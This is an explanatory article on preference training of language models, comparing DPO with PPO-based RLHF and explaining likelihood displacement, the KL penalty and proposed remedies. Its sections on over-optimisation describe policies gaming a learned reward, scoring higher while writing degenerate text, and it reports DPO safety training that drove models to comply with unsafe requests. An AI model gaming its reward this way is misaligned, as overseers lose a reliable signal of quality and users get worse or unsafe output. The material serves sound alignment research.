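# Does PPO-based RLHF share the failure modes of DPO, and what does the KL penalty change?

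## What do DPO and PPO optimise, and where does the reference policy enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only learnt to predict text does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it on written examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then show people several answers to one prompt and record which they prefer. RLHF uses these preferences to train the model further. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did this with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a similar method for GPT-3.

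Both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, for the training itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) then showed that a plain classification loss on the recorded preferences has the same ideal solution, without reinforcement learning. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run, but it fails in some counterintuitive ways. For example, it can make the preferred answers less probable. Whether PPO fails in the same ways depends a good deal on how each method uses a frozen copy of the starting model.

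The policy, $\pi$, is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this is most often the instruction-tuned model that training starts from, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint of the same run. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long response has a large negative log-probability.

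### From comparisons to a reward

The raw material is a set of preference pairs: a prompt, the response a person preferred ($y_w$) and the one they passed over ($y_l$). To get from pairs to numbers, both methods normally assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

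$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation uses this property.

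In PPO-based RLHF, the developer next trains a reward model, usually the fine-tuned language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which makes the observed choices as likely as possible. The labels are noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the right reward gap for many pairs is modest.

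### The shared objective

With a reward in hand, the obvious thing to do is to maximise it. RLHF instead maximises the reward minus a charge for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

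The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from the reference's. It is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a response that the policy never produces adds nothing, however probable it was under the reference. A response that the policy has made much more common than it was under the reference adds a lot.

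Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and preserves some randomness in the output. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent, which was necessary because the human labellers judged only style. Rafailov and colleagues also say the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and add that it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

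A larger coefficient β penalises distance from the reference policy more heavily. Notation varies between papers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, writes the coefficient as 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. All values below follow the convention of the formula above.

### The optimum, and DPO in four steps

The objective has an exact solution, and DPO follows from it by algebra. The derivation below is from Rafailov and colleagues, and Lambert writes it out line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training.

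1. **Solve for the best policy.** Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the problem of minimising the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$. The quantity in square brackets does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x)$. What remains is a KL divergence plus a constant, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide. Hence
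$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$
2. **Turn it round.** Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$.
3. **Substitute into Bradley–Terry.** Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both members of a pair, and only the difference in rewards counts, so it cancels.
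4. **Fit the policy.** Put the trainable policy where $\pi^*$ stood and maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

To illustrate the formula for the optimum, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 10, the optimal policy stays close to the reference, with probabilities 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. At β = 1, the probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.1, the third response has a probability above 99.9%. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever the value of β.

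In the DPO loss, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference replaces the reward model's score and is called the implicit reward. The margin $m$ is the log-ratio for $y_w$ minus the log-ratio for $y_l$, before multiplying by β. It measures how much the log-probability gap between $y_w$ and $y_l$ has grown since training began. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so $m$ is zero and the loss is log 2 for any β.

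One part of the loss gradient raises the log-probability of $y_w$, and the other, called the negative gradient, lowers the log-probability of $y_l$. Both parts have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is largest for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly and shrinks towards zero as the margin $m$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

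Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any reward function up to a constant per prompt, so the change of variables loses no generality. But DPO's equivalence with the original objective concerns the ideal solution. It assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry and that the pairs determine the reward of every response that matters, which a finite dataset does not do. To compare the two ways of fitting a reward in practice, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same summarisation pairs in the same order. DPO's implicit reward picked the preferred summary less accurately on validation data, at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. One explanation they suggest is that a reward model can change its score through a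 single output layer, whereas DPO has to shift the log-probabilities of many tokens to produce the same change.

### One PPO update

PPO optimises the objective directly, by trial and error. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) describes an update token by token. The current policy first generates a response to each prompt in a batch, without using any human-written or pre-recorded answers. This sampling took more than 95% of training time in the paper's runs. The reward model then gives each finished response a single score.

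Next comes the charge for distance. Every token $y_t$ receives its own small reward,

$$r_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ stands for the prompt together with the tokens written so far. The last token receives the reward model's score on top. If the policy gave a token probability 0.30 and the reference gave it 0.20, then at β = 0.05 the charge is about 0.02. Fifty such tokens cost about one unit of reward. A token that the policy finds less likely than the reference does earns a small credit, but averaged over the policy's own samples the total charge cannot be negative, because it is β times the KL divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still gives this arrangement as the usual one.

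A single score at the end of a response gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict from a partial response how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is, roughly, the reward that followed minus the value model's prediction. The update makes a token more likely in that context if its advantage is positive, meaning more reward followed than predicted, and less likely if its advantage is negative.

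The last ingredient is clipping. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples without letting the policy run away. They form the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right],$$

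where $A_t$ is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, the objective stops improving once that probability passes 0.12. For a token with a negative advantage it stops improving below 0.08. Then the policy draws a new batch, and the count starts again from wherever it now stands.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that drops the value model, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) clips the probability ratio between the current and previous policies and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy, so the penalty is part of the loss rather than the reward.

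### Clipping is not the KL penalty

Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from the previous iterate, a few gradient steps ago, while the KL penalty restrains how far it moves from the fixed reference over the whole of training. Small changes can add up, so a policy can stay within the clipping range at every update and still end up far from where it started.

Clipping also does not strictly bound the individual step. It removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not limit the ratio or the KL divergence itself (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). In some RLHF runs, clipping has almost no effect. Ivison and colleagues take one gradient step per batch of fresh samples, so the ratio is still one when they compute the gradient, and there is nothing to clip. In a set-up like theirs, of the two, only the KL penalty affects the policy.

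The literature also makes it easy to confuse the reference policy with the previous policy. Schulman and colleagues tested a KL penalty with an adjustable β, but it measured the distance from the previous policy and was an alternative to clipping. It did somewhat worse than clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with a best normalised score of 0.74 against 0.82, but that result has no bearing on the penalty in RLHF. In their appendix, Ivison and colleagues print the reference policy in the denominator of the clipped ratio, where the original algorithm has the previous policy.

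The β of RLHF need not stay fixed either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller that adjusts β to reach it. The controller raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below, by at most 2% per update. Most later implementations went back to a constant β. Ivison and colleagues use 0.05 for most of their PPO runs, and Lambert observes in *Lecture 10* of the same course that many recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents have no KL term.

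### The same β in two places

In PPO, β multiplies a penalty on responses that the policy has just written. Raising β increases the penalty on every sampled response that has drifted from the reference policy, including responses unlike any that labellers compared. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) stress in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the KL divergence regularises PPO on the samples it generates beyond the preference dataset.

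DPO draws no samples from the policy during training. Its loss uses four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference, all for responses already in the dataset. The algorithm never measures the KL divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, entering only through the reference model in the loss. In that loss, β sets how large the log-probability margin $m$ must be to fit a given preference. To fit a preference of 90%, $\beta m$ must reach about 2.2, which requires a margin of 22 units of log-probability at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore requires more movement to fit the same label, as the theory predicts, but the margin only measures how one response moves relative to the other. The loss does not restrict where the rest of the probability goes. β can therefore have quite different effects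 on training in PPO and DPO, even though both uses come from the same formula.

For the same reason, β values are not comparable between DPO and PPO. Ivison and colleagues chose 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for most of their PPO runs after separate searches, but this difference does not mean that their PPO models were constrained five times as strongly to stay near the reference policy. Comparing β is risky even between two PPO runs, because reward models differ widely in the range of their scores and the optimum depends only on the reward divided by β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β.

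### Three ways to fail

Likelihood displacement happens when preferred responses become less likely while the training loss improves. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −50, and training takes the preferred one to −60 and the dispreferred one to −90. The margin grows by 30 and the DPO loss drops, but the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues saw the implicit rewards of both responses generally decrease in their DPO runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning.

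Preference overfitting means driving the margin far beyond what the true preference probabilities justify. If 70% of people prefer $y_w$, the correct reward gap is 0.85, and at β = 0.1 the correct margin is 8.5. But a typical dataset has only one label for each pair, which looks the same as a unanimous preference. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that the best-fitting reward gap is infinite.

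Over-optimisation is a fall in true quality while the learned reward keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made it measurable by tracking a "gold" reward, which stands in for human judgement, alongside the proxy reward used to train the policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it similarly, as the regime in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. The proxy can be an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO and its variants. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues observed over-optimisation in PPO runs that used clipping throughout, at the usual 0.2. Two of their one-billion-parameter models drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and began running whole sentences together without spaces. Both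 scored higher than the other runs on the full objective, even after the KL penalty was subtracted, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

Overfitting, displacement and over-optimisation can all occur in one run, but each can also occur without the others. If a prompt has only two possible responses, their probabilities sum to one, so a growing margin must raise the probability of the preferred response, and displacement is impossible. Overfitting is still possible, because the margin can grow without limit as the other response's probability approaches zero. When there are more possible responses, displacement can occur without overfitting, because a pair can reach exactly the right margin while both of its responses become less likely and an unlabelled response gains the lost probability. Over-optimisation can occur even if the reward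 model matches human preferences on every response in its dataset, because it can still give high scores to kinds of bad text that the dataset doesn't contain.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting on similar grounds. Over-optimisation arises when the labelled data do not cover all the alternatives, which leaves no way to evaluate the responses the policy is moving towards. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Asking ten more people about the same pair would bring the fitted margin closer to the truth, but it would provide no information about responses outside the pair.

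## Why can DPO lower the probability of the responses it is told to prefer?

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this under-specification in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They plot two training runs on a dataset of Reddit summaries. The margin grows in both runs, but the log-probabilities of both responses rise overall in one and fall in the other.

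Under-specification explains why the probability of $y_w$ can fall while the loss falls, but not why training would lower that probability. Half of every update acts to raise it, so something else must outweigh that half.

### A model in which displacement cannot happen

Suppose each response $y$ had its own independent logit $z_y$, with $\pi(y) = e^{z_y} / \sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$. The gap $\log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)$ is then $z_{y_w} - z_{y_l}$, because the sum cancels. One gradient step on a pair raises $z_{y_w}$ by $c$, lowers $z_{y_l}$ by $c$ and leaves every other logit unchanged, where $c$ is the learning rate times the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

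The log-probability of $y_w$ gains $c$ from its own logit and loses whatever the log of the sum gains, which for a small step is $c\,(\pi(y_w) - \pi(y_l))$. Hence

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx c\,\big(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)\big).$$

This is never negative, since no probability exceeds one. The conclusion holds for a step of any size, because the sum grows by a factor of at most $e^c$, and the term for $y_w$ grows by exactly that factor. Pushing down $y_l$ frees some probability, but in this model $y_w$ never loses probability to another response.

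Razin, Malladi and colleagues prove a similar result for the last layer of a real network in *Unintentional Unalignment*. If training on one pair of single-token responses adjusts only the output layer and holds the network's internal representation of the prompt fixed, $y_w$ cannot lose probability. Their calculation contains the same factor, $1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)$. Displacement with such a pair therefore requires training to change the prompt's representation, which both responses share.

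### What shared weights change

A language model has no separate number for each response. The same weights produce the probabilities of both, so an update that pushes $y_l$ down also moves $y_w$. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. Yuan and colleagues show that after one small step

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx c\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

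The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how far the two responses depend on the same weights in the same way. The log-probability of the preferred response falls exactly when this overlap exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, suppose the squared norms are 4 for $y_w$ and 9 for $y_l$. With an overlap of 2, the log-probability of $y_w$ rises by $2c$ and that of $y_l$ falls by $7c$. With an overlap of 5, they fall by $c$ and $4c$. The margin grows in both cases because, to first order, its rate of change is $c\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative.

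If the overlap exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$ instead, both responses become more likely, even though training is meant to stop the model from producing $y_l$. Yuan and colleagues report that $g_l$ often has the larger norm, which makes it more common for both probabilities to fall than for both to rise. They also prove, in simplified settings, that the overlap grows as the two responses share more tokens.

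The loss for training a reward model has the same form as DPO's, so the scores of both responses can fall together there too. If the scores of all responses to a prompt fall by the same amount, PPO's optimum doesn't change, because it depends only on differences in reward. DPO's scores can't all fall together in this way, because they are log-probabilities, and any probability that $y_w$ loses must go to other responses.

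### Where the probability goes

The overlap condition does not identify which responses gain probability. To find out, Razin and colleagues analyze the last stage of the network. At each position, the network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, its unembedding $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$. The analysis treats both kinds of vector as directly trainable and does not model the layers that produce $h$.

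Take a pair whose responses are one token each. A DPO step then does the following:

1. It moves the unembedding of $y_w$ towards $h$ and that of $y_l$ away from it. On its own, this is the harmless case above.
2. It moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, since this widens the gap between the two logits.
3. The move in $h$ changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary, by an amount proportional to $W_z\cdot(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$. Tokens that appear in neither response can gain more than $y_w$ does.

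Putting these together, the log-probability of $y_w$ changes less favourably the larger the quantity

$$W_{y_w}\cdot W_{y_l} \;+\; \sum_{z\neq y_w,\,y_l}\pi(z\mid x)\;W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big).$$

The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when the unembeddings of tokens that already have high probability point in the direction of the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings.

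A crude example shows how the opposite of the preferred response can gain probability. Let the vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" be the single numbers +1, −1 and −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction (−1) − (−2), which is positive. The logit of "Yes" therefore rises, that of "No" falls, and that of "Never" falls twice as fast, so the margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended. But, for a small move in $h$, "No" loses probability whenever "Never" is less than twice as probable as "Yes". The example leaves out the first step in the list, which pushes "No" up, so the net result depends on which effect is stronger.

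Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but they are known to encode meaning roughly linearly, so subtracting one negative word's unembedding from another's removes much of the negation they share. Razin and colleagues found that what remains often has a large component orthogonal to $W_{y_w}$, which can raise the probability of words unrelated or opposed in meaning to $y_w$.

### One prompt and one token

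They tested this in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest fall during training.

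| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | spelling variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no"; also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; also "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
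| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The drops range from 0.21 to 0.96, but their size is a poor measure of harm. The largest, in Llama-3-8B, moved probability from "Yes" to the same word capitalized differently or with a leading space, which a user would hardly notice. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as $y_w$, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. The catastrophic cases in the table come from pairs of responses with similar meanings.

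Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, responses with many tokens, or the supervised stage before DPO. The experiment also shows that none of these is necessary, since an eight-billion-parameter model showed the effect on one prompt with one-token answers, and models without the supervised stage behaved similarly. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that pulls the margin towards a finite target, produced similar results, so displacement does not depend on a loss that rewards ever-larger margins.

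### Predicting which pairs cause it

With longer responses, the output layer itself becomes a shared parameter. Lowering a token at one position of $y_l$ changes that token's unembedding, and the change carries over to every position of $y_w$ where the hidden embedding points in a similar direction. The full expression sums over all pairs of positions, with a coefficient for each that depends on the model's next-token predictions. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients to be mostly positive in practice and set them all to one. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

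$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions of each response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in $y_w$. The formula closely resembles the overlap condition of Yuan and colleagues with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It needs only one forward pass over the data, so a developer can compute it before training.

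To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They took five subsets of 512 pairs from the bottom to the top of the ranking and ran DPO on each separately. In every model, the probability of the preferred responses fell further in subsets with higher scores. High-scoring subsets produced severe displacement, while in the lowest-scoring ones the preferred responses became more likely. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits between the two texts and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. AlpacaFarm, a second dataset, gave similar results.

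One weakness is that the raw score partly depends on response length. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a long $y_l$ adds more positive terms and raises the score. The same team therefore divided by the response lengths when filtering data.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) partly challenges this account. In its experiment, one gradient step on a single pair raised $y_w$ and lowered $y_l$, as intended, and also raised responses similar in meaning to $y_w$. The paper attributes displacement to training on many pairs together, when the gradient from one pair affects related responses in another. The two findings are compatible. By the overlap condition, a single step on a sufficiently distinct pair should raise $y_w$, and the low-CHES subsets behaved this way. Razin and colleagues also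 derive when interference between pairs can worsen displacement. The obvious case is a response preferred for one prompt and rejected for another, but they show that pairs that don't contradict each other can also lower the probability of each other's preferred responses. Their one-prompt runs show only that displacement can occur without such interference.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting compliance

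The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. They treated refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label.

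DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in this data rewarded helpfulness, so the trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training does not explain the drop. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites one prompt from the experiment, asking how a terrorist organisation might infiltrate a government agency, that Gemma refused before DPO and complied with afterwards.

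The composition of the data explains much of this. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were trained to prefer one refusal to another. This resembles training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and probability shifted from refusals to compliant responses. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest length-normalised CHES scores, and training on either type alone also lowered the refusal rate.

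It is unclear how common such outcomes are. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal. They note that many developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, where displacement may often be harmless because many answers are acceptable. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any probability that a correct solution loses goes to a wrong one. They suggest that this may explain earlier reports that DPO worsened mathematical performance.

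### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from the negative gradient. Logits are turned into probabilities by the softmax function. Because of how its gradient works, a step that only pushes one token down also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. After a fairly large step ($c = 1$), the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third tokens lost probability although training pushed down only the fourth. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and find that it is worse when the distribution is already peaked and when the token pushed down was already unlikely.

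Both conditions are common when the pairs come from a fixed dataset, since the model may assign both responses a low probability. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of $y_w$, $y_l$, rephrasings of both and several other kinds of text, all of which became less likely during DPO. To find out where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in $y_w$. The sum of these rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The model had therefore become much more confident in its most likely next tokens, but this doesn't show that any particular complete response became more likely, because the most likely tokens at successive positions need not form a sentence.

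Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. In the linear, one-token setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse, the positive gradient on $y_w$ exactly cancels the side effects of the negative gradient on every other logit. If the 0.20 token in the example is $y_w$, a complete DPO step of the same size raises its probability to 0.41. The objection is correct for that setting, but the cancellation is less complete in longer responses. Once $y_w$ and $y_l$ diverge, the negative gradient acts in contexts that occur only in $y_l$, where no matching positive gradient cancels it. Through shared weights, the squeezing in those contexts could then lower the probability of $y_w$. Ren and Sutherland say that the effect becomes more complicated in full sequences, and they leave a detailed analysis to future work.

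Later papers build on the squeezing account more than they test it against the alternative. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the effect in models that process both images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", responses that the model already rates as poor but still contribute a large, noisy gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to curvature, because negative-gradient updates make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO.

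### Does it matter who wrote the responses?

If squeezing is worst for unlikely responses, pairs sampled from the model should be less prone to it. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) reach the same prediction in a different way in *3D-Properties*. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the likelihood of $y_l$, the degradation of training into merely suppressing $y_l$, and the dispersion of probability to unseen responses.

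Their derivation differentiates the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities. The derivative for $y_l$ is larger than that for $y_w$ by the ratio $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$, which grows without limit as $\pi(y_l)$ approaches zero. But training adjusts the model's weights, and with respect to the weights, the two parts of the DPO gradient always have coefficients of equal size. The growing ratio therefore comes from the choice to differentiate with respect to probabilities. Their argument that reward-model training escapes these failures has the same problem. It relies on the gradients on the reward model's two scores balancing, but DPO's gradients on its two implicit rewards balance in exactly the same way.

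The experiments do not depend on that derivation. In a small network with four prompts and ten responses, the preferred responses first gained probability, then lost it to responses that were not in any pair. This effect was weakest when both responses in each pair started out likely. Yan and colleagues then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the 13-billion-parameter model's solutions before DPO, 37.1% after DPO on pairs the model had written itself, and 26.8% after DPO on pairs from other sources. For the 33-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44.5%, 47.5% and 46.6%, so pairs from other sources still helped the larger model, but less than its own pairs did.

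However, on-policy data does not reliably prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used pairs sampled from the model being trained, and displacement was severe. When Razin and colleagues replaced them with human-labelled responses from various other models, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall. The difference between $y_w$ and $y_l$ evidently mattered more here than where they came from.

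### Why the reference policy does not hold the preferred response in place

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but that penalty need not keep $y_w$ close to its original probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from a second objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset.

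Each response contributes $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the KL divergence. This contribution is smallest when $\pi$ is $1/e$, or about 37%, of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full divergence is still smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every response, because probability removed from one response goes to others and raises their contributions. A penalty that covers only $y_w$ and $y_l$ leaves out those increases. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some unlabelled response has a reward at least as high as the labelled ones, every optimum of the objective with this narrower penalty puts both labelled responses at or below 37% of their reference probability.

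The proof is about optima and does not show that gradient descent reaches them. It does show that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only two, and a penalty over only two favours displacement.

### Remedies

Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests removing the pairs that cause the preferred response's probability to drop. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is expensive when people have labelled it, and they did not test whether such filtering helps with general instruction following.

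Another approach keeps the data and weakens the negative gradient. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the implicit reward of $y_l$ by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5, a factor of 0.75 changes the movement of $y_w$ from −1 to +0.25, and the margin grows by 2 instead of 3. When the gradients overlap, a smaller $f$ helps $y_w$ but usually slows the margin's growth. On UltraFeedback test pairs, Yang and colleagues calculated that lowering $f$ would favour $y_w$ in 71.4% of cases and reduce the margin in 81.7%. They recommend a factor close to 1 and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

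Yan and colleagues tried a similar idea, Flex-DPO, which uses separate β values for the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. With β set to 0.1 for $y_w$, lowering it for $y_l$ improved poem writing at first, but values below about 0.08 gave no consistent further gain. They suspect that when the negative gradient is too weak, training becomes more like ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

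Pipano and colleagues instead change the penalty used to derive the loss. Their method, SquaredPO, gives each response an effective β equal to the nominal β divided by $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the coefficient on $y_w$ rises as $y_w$ becomes less likely. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

Ren and Sutherland propose the least intuitive remedy, which is to train on the dispreferred responses as well during the supervised stage, so that these responses are no longer unlikely when DPO begins to lower their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one from the usual pipeline, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. By six epochs, these win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

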